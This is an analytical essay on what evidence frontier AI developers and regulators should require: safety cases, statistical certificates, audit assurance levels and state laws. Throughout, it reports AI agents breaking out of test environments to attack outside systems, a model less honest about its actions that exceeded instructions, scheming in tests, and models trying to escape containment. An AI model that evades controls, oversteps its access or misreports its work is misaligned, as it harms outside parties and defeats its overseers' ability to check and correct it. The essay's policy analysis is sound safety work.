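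A ban is sometimes the right response to missing proof. Most countries with rules on the subject forbid starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, partly because no test beforehand could show that the child and its descendants would be unharmed. Supporters openly defend this as a ban. Anyone who expects superintelligent AI to be disastrous by default, as Collman and colleagues do, can defend a ban on frontier AI in the same way. It would have to cover training and testing as well as release, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests.

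Ryan Greenblatt makes the political argument for this position in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a 2025 Redwood Research essay. He argues that evidence about the risk will probably be sparse, and that AI companies can hide unfavorable evidence or avoid looking for it. Sparse evidence seems to justify going ahead if critics have to prove danger, but pausing if developers have to prove safety.

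Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof, but doubts that this would stop them. He expects them to write bad safety cases, and doesn't think pointing this out would be enough to trigger strong action. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits that expectation. In the months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, it had no proof that they wouldn't, but it delayed training only after the break-in.

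### A promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to follow a rule of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

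Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
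- **The political climate had turned against regulation.** Anthropic had hoped that models crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments gave priority to competitiveness and growth instead.
- **One company might be unable to meet the later requirements.** Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting a model from theft by the most capable states. RAND calls that level of security "currently not possible" and expects it to need help from national security agencies.

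Competition connects these reasons. A requirement that one company cannot meet alone would have meant an open-ended pause while its rivals carried on.

Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets nonbinding public goals and requires a published risk report every three to six months.

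The earlier policy had some effect while it was practical to follow. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. Anthropic gave up the pledge where keeping it might have been most burdensome. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July, whereas the FAA kept its 1988 guidance on system safety for 36 years. Anthropic is revising a rule that binds Anthropic itself, although frequent revision may suit a technology that changes this fast.

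This is good evidence that a company in a race will not keep a very costly promise. It is much weaker evidence about a rule that a government enforces on every company, because only foreign rivals could gain by ignoring it.

### Lower the bar

One could argue from Anthropic's experience that the standard was wrong because it ignored the benefits of AI and the rivals who would not follow it. Benefits can justify a higher limit on risk, as they do for a cancer drug, but a regulator would still need evidence that the system stays below that limit.

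Feakins and colleagues consider a risk assessment that ignores costs. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so if the severity of extinction is effectively infinite, even a negligible probability of it produces an infinite risk, and nothing could pass. They suggest that HSE's test of gross disproportion, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), eases the problem.

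But ALARP cannot help if the severity is treated as infinite. Any reduction in the probability would then justify any finite cost, so no cost could be disproportionate. The principle works only if what would be lost is given a finite value, and estimates of that value differ by many orders of magnitude depending on how people value future generations.

A careful developer may reasonably believe that the world is safer if it stays at the frontier than if it leaves the frontier to careless rivals. But every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all act on it, none will stop. Even a developer that is right has shown only that its system is the less dangerous choice, and the system could still be very dangerous. The developer should then report the risk it is taking, and not claim to have met a standard it has set aside.

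### Keep AI out of uses where lives depend on it

A narrower rule would keep the existing standard for safety-critical systems and exclude AI from them until it meets that standard. Khlaaf and Myers West argue for this, mainly with military systems in mind. The objection that the standard is a hidden ban largely doesn't apply to this rule, because a hospital or an army that cannot use a model for one dangerous task can still use it for correspondence.

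They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of *safety revisionism*, meaning the replacement of safety engineering's methods and terms with vaguer substitutes. In computer security, for example, "red-teaming" is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. In AI it has come to mean prompting a model to see whether it produces harmful output. The use of "safety case" has changed too. Google DeepMind's framework describes setting a robustness target on the basis of a safety case, whereas engineers first set a limit on risk and then use the safety case to show that the system meets it. A developer that derives the target from its own safety case is therefore choosing for itself how much risk is acceptable.

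Khlaaf and Myers West, following Starr, see this as a sign of an autocratic approach to risk. They want bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and the judiciary to decide how many deaths are acceptable, from which uses and for whose benefit. They admit this could take decades. Until then, existing limits would apply to AI as they do to other equipment.

Current language models might fall well short of those limits. Safety engineers grade a protective function by how often it fails when needed, and at the lowest of the four integrity levels it must work at least nine times in ten. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20% after minor changes to the prompt's form. If a model's refusals were the protective function, those rates would put it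 near or below the bottom of the scale. The comparison is crude, because the switches went in both directions and the prompts may not resemble ordinary use.

Some people would judge AI by average human performance instead, since companies offer it as a replacement for human labour. Khlaaf and Myers West reject that benchmark for defence. Safety analysis considers the harm a system might do while attempting its task, not how well it does the task on average, and AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures. For example, they report that Israeli forces have used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when selecting targets in Gaza, despite evidence that such models are poor at Arabic. An officer may know what a tired interpreter's mistakes look like, but a model can invent a fluent sentence that gives no cause for suspicion.

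This is a good reason not to treat the human average as sufficient, but a weaker reason to ignore the comparison. If a medical system fails in strange ways but still kills fewer patients than doctors do, excluding it leads to more deaths. A regulator could require both an analysis of the system's own kinds of failure and a comparison with people, preferably competent people rather than average ones, as Britain does for automated vehicles.

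The rule protects only the uses it applies to, so it would not have covered the CrowdStrike outage, which spread through ordinary office computers, or the break-ins that began in developers' tests. Khlaaf and Myers West treated claims about AI systems acting autonomously against their developers' safeguards as speculative, but they were writing in 2025, before OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them. Their complaint that developers promise to prevent "catastrophe" without defining it is still fair.

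### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, try to make the standard achievable by changing the evidence it requires. Examiners would sample a neural network's behaviour and calculate an upper bound on how often it fails, rather than inspect its internal workings. A public authority would first set δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure (which corresponds to *p\**), and ε, the range of disturbances that the system must cope with, such as glare or a scratched lens on a car's camera.

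The calculation uses two existing tools, RoMA for a single input and gRoMA for a whole category of inputs. For a network that recognises pedestrians, it goes like this:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and make many random variations of it within ε.
2. For each variation, record how much confidence the network has in the most likely wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, try a mathematical transformation that might make them fit.
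4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a random variation would produce an error.
5. Repeat this for a random sample of pedestrian images, average the results, and add a margin for sampling error.

The bell curve lets examiners estimate probabilities too small to observe. But a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, and the most extreme of a thousand samples usually lies only a little beyond three. The estimate therefore depends on a part of the curve where the examiners have no data. Butler and Finelli faced the same problem when they extended their reliability curves.

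The margin for sampling error is a further obstacle. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. With *N* images and confidence *c*,

margin = √(−ln(1 − *c*) / 2*N*).

Levy and Perl illustrate their method with an automatic braking system and set δ at one in a billion per hour, as in aviation. To bring the margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence, examiners would need

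*N* = 4.6 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) = 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images,

even if they found no chance of error in any of them. At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. It would also give a limit per image, and a camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. Their braking example explains the procedure but does not certify a real system, which they leave for future work.

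The method is practical for a larger δ, since a margin of one in a hundred needs only about 23,000 images. Researchers have compared RoMA's estimates with exact calculations on networks of about 300 neurons that help aircraft avoid collisions, and the two differed by less than 1%. In a test on a language model, RoMA estimated that the model was robust to 94.44% of random typing errors, and the true figure was 94.61%. That error is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

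When inputs contain typing errors, a language model's scores often fail the check for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee does not hold even if the estimate is accurate. Levy and Perl suggest changing ε to a kind of variation for which the check usually succeeds, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The certificate would then be valid for those replacements but would not cover the typing errors that users still make.

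The bound provides almost no assurance against rare catastrophe. It does not cover deliberate attacks, inputs outside ε or events unlike anything in the tests. Levy and Perl warn that random sampling can miss a narrow set of inputs with catastrophic results, leading examiners to certify an unsafe system. They also list the governance of general-purpose models among their unsolved problems. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face took a long series of actions towards a goal, and that hazard cannot be described as a range of input changes such as glare or spelling mistakes.

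Their most useful idea for general-purpose AI is that the authority announces the acceptable risk before anyone tests the system, so a developer cannot choose the limit after seeing the result.

### Proof instead of sampling

A mathematical proof can cover every case that its assumptions allow, including rare ones that a sample would miss. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed an approach to AI safety based on such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

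- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it will not.

It may be that no one could construct the proofs. Levy and Perl report that the most exact methods become unworkable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Feakins and colleagues also expect formal methods to be hard to apply to general-purpose networks, because engineers have long questioned how practical these methods are even for simpler software.

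Supporters can answer that the verifier could check each plan or program the network produces, and reject any without a proof, instead of analysing the whole network. The world model and the specification would then be the hard parts to get right. Engineers have good equations for the flow of electricity through a grid, but nobody has equations for how a billion conversations will affect the people in them. A flawless proof based on a poor world model would not make a system safe, just as meeting its specification did not make the MCAS software on the 737 MAX safe.

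Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder, built its Safeguarded AI programme around these ideas. One part was meant to develop a general-purpose way of using AI with such guarantees, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists it as cancelled. ARIA (2025) explained in November that several frontier models in a row had exceeded expectations, and that the programme would probably not have selected any of the teams applying for the next phase.

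The programme now relies on the AI progress that changed its plans. ARIA is paying for an open-source toolkit that "fleets of AI agents" would use to make software and other products that come with proofs. To show what agents can already do, it cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program without human help, a job that might have taken an engineer two to 17 weeks.

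Machine-checked proofs make the standard easier to meet for some of the things AI produces. If an AI system wrote the control software for a pump and supplied a proof, a small, well-understood program could check the proof, and nobody would have to trust the AI. Engineers would still have to get the requirements right. The proof would not show whether the AI system itself was safe to connect to the internet or release to the public, which is what a certifier of general-purpose models would need to know.

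### Safety cases in name only

Developers who cannot meet the standard may still produce the kinds of documents it uses, such as safety cases. Feakins and colleagues take the phrase "paper safety" from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

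Safety cases for frontier AI could go the same way. The literature justifies them by the method's record in safety-critical industries, but Feakins and colleagues point out that this record offers little support if AI developers leave out what made the method work. Some of the published examples concentrate on the moment of release and also depart from ordinary practice in how they argue. One claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites evidence, but omits the reasoning that should connect the two. Others count only harms above a certain size, which leads Feakins and colleagues to ask whether a system that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. They also note that none of the work they surveyed had gone through formal peer review.

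Feakins and colleagues offer a better example, in which a developer examines two hazards, a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and one that conceals its real aims, and records what it did about each during development, at release and afterwards. The developer must still make the hardest decision, which is whether to accept the risk that remains. Feakins and colleagues mention research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, which reduced the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. A developer might accept the remaining risk after a result like that. But a rate just under 1% could mean nearly 10,000 incidents in a million similar situations, and the developer's willingness to accept that risk is not evidence that the public should accept it.

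Greenblatt thinks the safety case format itself does harm, because researchers who have to write one start looking for arguments that the model is safe. This is worse at a company that would release the model anyway, since the document then serves mainly to make the company look good. Greenblatt would have companies publish a *risk report* instead, with the main evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. Outside experts without a financial interest would review it and could ask for more information. The report might include a safety case, but only as one document for the reviewers to criticise.

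Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described a badly made safety case. A good one collects evidence about risk throughout development, and safety engineers have argued for years about the tendency of safety cases to confirm what their authors already believe. Khlaaf and Myers West add that engineers can counter this tendency by writing down the claims that would defeat the argument and then investigating them. These replies answer the complaint about the format but do less to answer the one about incentives, because the Nimrod's flawed safety case came from an industry that knew how to write good ones.

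Risk reports are open to the burden-of-proof argument that Greenblatt himself sets out, because a report that finds no strong evidence of danger may reassure people when the company has not looked hard enough. Anthropic's 2026 policy is nevertheless close to his proposal. It provides for regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside reviewers who see them with few or no redactions and comment publicly. Anthropic chooses the reviewers and still decides whether to release the model.

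## What a proportionate standard of evidence would require

A risk report or a safety case can contain a great deal of evidence or very little. Under a proportionate standard, the amount required in either format would depend on the harm the system could do. Developers would need stronger evidence if a failure would be more severe or harder to undo, if the system does more without a person checking, or if it could affect more people at once. Civil aviation already grades software through its integrity levels, though mainly by severity.

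Autonomy matters because each human check is a chance to catch a mistake. When a model suggests a line of code, a programmer can accept or reject it, but the same model working as an agent may change hundreds of files before anyone looks. Reach matters because all copies of a model share its flaws. A developer that cannot produce the evidence a more powerful use would require can instead reduce autonomy and reach, without altering the model, by limiting what it may do unsupervised and who may use it.

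### Three things to grade

A government can make the standard stricter by lowering *p\**, the highest tolerable chance of harm, or by raising *c*, the required confidence that the chance is no higher than *p\**. It can also require a check by someone who is more independent of the developer and has access to more of what the developer knows.

The error rate a standard allows and the strength of evidence it requires can vary independently. A hospital might accept fairly frequent errors from a model that drafts letters to patients, because a doctor reads each letter. It might still want excellent evidence of the error rate, because that rate determines how carefully the doctors must read.

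A good check needs both independence and access. A company's own safety team may see everything, but it works for the people who want to sell the model. An outside tester with an ordinary customer account is independent but sees only what customers see. The FAA similarly lacked full access to information when it approved the 737 MAX.

Announcing a lower *p\** takes only one sentence in a regulation, but raising *c* requires tests, time and often new research, and a better check requires companies to show outsiders things they would rather keep secret. Politicians may therefore be tempted to announce a strict limit without raising *c* or improving the check.

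### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for grading audits. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion about a developer. The levels do not measure how safe the developer is, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

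| Level | Typical length | Access | Rough cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that need skilled coaxing, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
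| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, incident records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sloppiness, selective reporting of test results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
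| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as very uncertain estimates. They concede that some professions would not call AAL-1 an audit, because the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding is useful, but a determined attacker will spend longer than three weeks.

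At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately performing badly, and confirm that the model they examined is the one the company released. AAL-3 adds continuous monitoring and an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself, and someone other than the company must pay the auditors. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow this level from arms control and think governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

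They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They want AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers, such as any company that has produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year, given some investment. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. With significant investment, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they called both dates uncertain.

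Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI models, and one works for UL Solutions, a successor to Merrill's testing laboratory. They may gain from demand for audits, but they know what auditors can currently do, and they are frank about the limits of the lower levels.

An AAL-1 audit of a released model would probably have missed the conditions behind the 2026 break-ins, which arose in the developers' own test environments. AAL-2 auditors would at least have interviewed OpenAI's staff and read its incident records, where they might have found the warnings that OpenAI reportedly missed. But even then, an audit that ended in May could not have caught a fault introduced in June. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions on which it depends, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. CrowdStrike's certificate, for example, did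 not cover the update that caused the 2024 outage.

### How doubts add up

Auditors can establish that a developer's evidence is genuine, but someone still has to judge whether the argument built on it is sound. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify that judgement in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They used an existing safety case template, which argues that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm through cyberattacks. Its main claim is that releasing the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The two supporting claims are that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

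Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The analysts first check that the main claim follows logically from the supporting claims. Outsiders whose job is to find flaws then help them look for *defeaters*, which are reasons part of the argument might be wrong. Finally, the analysts estimate the probability that each component is sound and combine the estimates.

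They combined them in two ways. If *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the doubts about the *n* components, then confidence in the whole is

1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₙ*) by the "sum of doubts", or

(1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × … × (1 − *dₙ*) by the "product".

The sum is the more cautious method, because it holds even if a mistake in one component makes a mistake in another more likely. The product assumes that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues tried both on a fragment of the cyber case with seven components. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in every component, because

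1 − (7 × 0.007) = 95.1% and 0.993⁷ = 95.2%.

A whole safety case is much larger. If it had 70 components, each with the same 99.3% confidence, adding up the 0.7% chances of error would leave only 51% confidence in the conclusion, and multiplying the confidence levels would give 61%. Restoring 95% would require more than 99.9% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3% to be very hard to reach where a component involves a prediction, such as what attackers will do with the model next year.

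The component estimates are themselves hard to obtain. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Barrett and colleagues had language models play all the experts, so that anyone could rerun the exercise and read the reasoning. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and models trained on much the same text may overlook the same danger. Barrett and colleagues found confidence hard to quantify, but concluded that trying is worthwhile partly because it leads to better safety cases.

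Their result applies to an argument in which every component must hold. A developer could instead offer several independent arguments for the same claim, as the Large Hadron Collider's reviewers did. It could also make a weaker claim, such as that the yearly chance of more than a stated number of deaths is below 1%, rather than that the model poses no unacceptable risk. A regulator would learn more from a well-supported modest claim than from a sweeping one with little support, even if it then decided that 1% was far too high.

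### What current law demands

Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no equivalent of aviation's software standard, so developers decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. The main laws leave much of that discretion in place, and none sets a numerical *p\**.

The EU's AI Act requires the most testing. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has published a template for companies that follow the code. The template includes a report on each model, independent external assessors and monitoring after release. Under the code, developers define their own criteria for acceptable risk,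 and in some cases they do not have to use outside evaluators, for example if they cannot find qualified ones. Developers do not need approval before release, but the European Commission can demand their evidence, test a model itself and order them to restrict or withdraw it.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a core regulatory template. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours to report an incident, but California allows 15 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI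 Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois and California count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, while New York sets the figure at 100.

Illinois also requires an annual independent audit starting in January 2028. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before final passage, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish it with redactions.

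These are good rules on independence and access, but the auditor's job is to check compliance. The developer writes the framework and chooses its thresholds, so a developer with a lax framework could follow it and pass. The penalties are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company with audit duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

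*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits for a different reason, saying that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet's objection would be strong if auditors had to decide whether a model was safe enough, but it is weaker against a compliance audit, which mostly checks whether the company did what it said it would do. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. That body might eventually supply the missing standards, though the companies subject to them would be writing them.

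The 2026 break-ins show a gap in the reporting duty. In the engrossed Illinois text, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. No one died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it met that exception. Anthropic's first three incidents, in which models attacked real systems through a connection left open by mistake, fit the exception even less well. A separate duty comes closer to covering such incidents, because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

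New York's position on audits is less clear. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* states that neither New York nor California requires annual audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough. But Akerman, a law firm, found no clear mechanism in New York or California for verifying that developers follow their frameworks.

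California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have authorised private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405, from the same year, would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their independence. Neither bill had made audits compulsory by July 2026, when Illinois became the first state to require them.

| Rule | Legal force | Main evidence | Outside check |
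|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Model evaluations, risk assessments, incident reports | External evaluators under the code, with exceptions; the Commission can test models |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | No annual audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | Much the same | No annual audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus an audit report | Annual compliance audit by a firm the developer hires |
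| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls | External auditor |

### What developers have promised

The last row refers to an agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

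OpenAI had published a more specific proposal for itself the day before. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

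The documentation would cover whether training rewards bad behaviour, such as cheating to earn a high score; whether the test environment can contain the model; and whether monitors would notice if it misbehaved. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would keep records of what agents do in a form nobody can alter, and that an alarm could pause a run automatically. It also notes that the guidelines do not cover internal use or release.

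According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI would also have someone from another team write a dissenting report on each safety case, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the training run. This is a sensible way to keep safety cases from becoming mere paperwork, since it makes someone responsible for finding flaws. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the process does more to improve the argument than to make the check independent.

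This proposal also covers the period after release, as Feakins and colleagues had urged. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it moved to public use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also states that the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, OpenAI later called for limits that all developers would share, but did not specify where the first threshold would lie or how a developer would pass it.

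Outside checks began on a small scale. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations and said these fulfilled the accord. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could work against their developers undetected. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but objects that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors cannot use the company's internal messaging system, and METR's assignment is narrower than the one it proposed.

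Apollo's four months and its access to unreleased models resemble AAL-2, but an AAL-2 audit would also cover how the company makes decisions. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Illinois will require that check from 2028 but will not require auditors to test the models, so a developer would need both arrangements to approach AAL-2.

### One standard, three systems

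When a small model suggests clearer wording in a writing tool, a bad suggestion might embarrass someone, but a person reads each one before using it. The developer needs to show that the model is far less capable than the frontier, that the product keeps users' drafts private, and that people can report problems. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers of less capable models, begins with cheap preliminary tests and adds stricter measures as a model becomes more capable. A competent developer can produce this evidence today, and nobody needs to audit it beforehand. If the tool ran on a frontier model instead, the developer would also have to account for that model's other abilities.

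The second system is a frontier coding agent with internet access. It can act for hours without supervision, and a mistake could delete a customer's data or damage someone else's computers. A proportionate standard would require:

- tests of its hacking ability with the safeguards switched off;
- a measured rate of unauthorised actions on realistic tasks;
- a measured rate at which monitors catch such actions, which testers can estimate by planting some;
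- evidence that limits on its permissions hold when it tries to get around them;
- a gradual release and an AAL-2 audit.

Some of this evidence can be statistical. Suppose society tolerates harm from unauthorised actions in one task out of 100,000. By the formula for failure-free testing, with tasks in place of hours, the developer would need about 300,000 tasks without such harm to show this with 95% confidence. A widely used agent can complete that many. The developer could also combine two rates that are easier to measure. If the agent exceeds its authority in one task out of 10,000, and monitors stop 95% of those actions before they do harm, the rate of harm is

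10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one task in 200,000.

This assumes that the monitors catch dangerous actions as often as harmless ones and that the test tasks resemble real ones. The figure also measures how often harm occurs but not how severe it is, so it offers little reassurance about a rare disaster.

Developers can produce most of this evidence now, and it can change their decision to release a model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions.

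The third case is a model that its developer rates at its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI calls this level Critical, and it includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached this level, and *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that it had.

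Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Together, the two steps could take an hour, which is fast for a company but much slower than the Slammer worm spread.

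A model at this level would need evidence that it cannot escape containment, that thieves cannot steal it, and that its developer is hiding nothing important. Developers can already test their containment, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape. But a failed attempt shows only that those models did not find a way out during the test. Checking what the developer might be hiding would require an audit of at least AAL-3, which no one can yet carry out.

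The developer therefore cannot produce the evidence that full, open use of the model would require. It can still lower the hazard by keeping the model off the internet, giving its strongest abilities only to vetted defenders, or leaving it unused. Each restriction reduces the model's autonomy or reach, and with it the proof needed. A developer could plausibly support a claim that 50 vetted security teams can use a model safely under supervision, but nobody could support that claim for millions of anonymous users.

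### Misclassified models and dependent auditors

A grading system fails if developers put a dangerous model in a low grade, and capability tests can miss dangerous abilities. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability nine times out of ten and never gives a false alarm. If 1% of small models have the ability, a small model that passes still has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having it. If half of all frontier models have it, a frontier model that passes has a 1 in 11 chance. The same result therefore justifies much less confidence in a frontier model. Regulators can allow for this by assigning each model a provisional grade based on its computing power and the abilities of similar models, and requiring strong evidence before lowering that grade. Some harmless models will then face unnecessary scrutiny, which takes money and time, but putting a dangerous model in a low grade could do far more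 harm.

Auditors have a reason to please whoever pays them, even if the fee does not depend on the result, because the client can hire someone else next year. The American steamboat inspectors of 1838 had the same problem because boat owners paid them. Brundage and colleagues argue that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, and they wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. They also suggest that no auditor should depend heavily on one client, which is hard to arrange with so few frontier developers. The Illinois law lets the state charge large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of administering the law. A possible solution is to fund audits with a similar fee and have the state assign the auditors.

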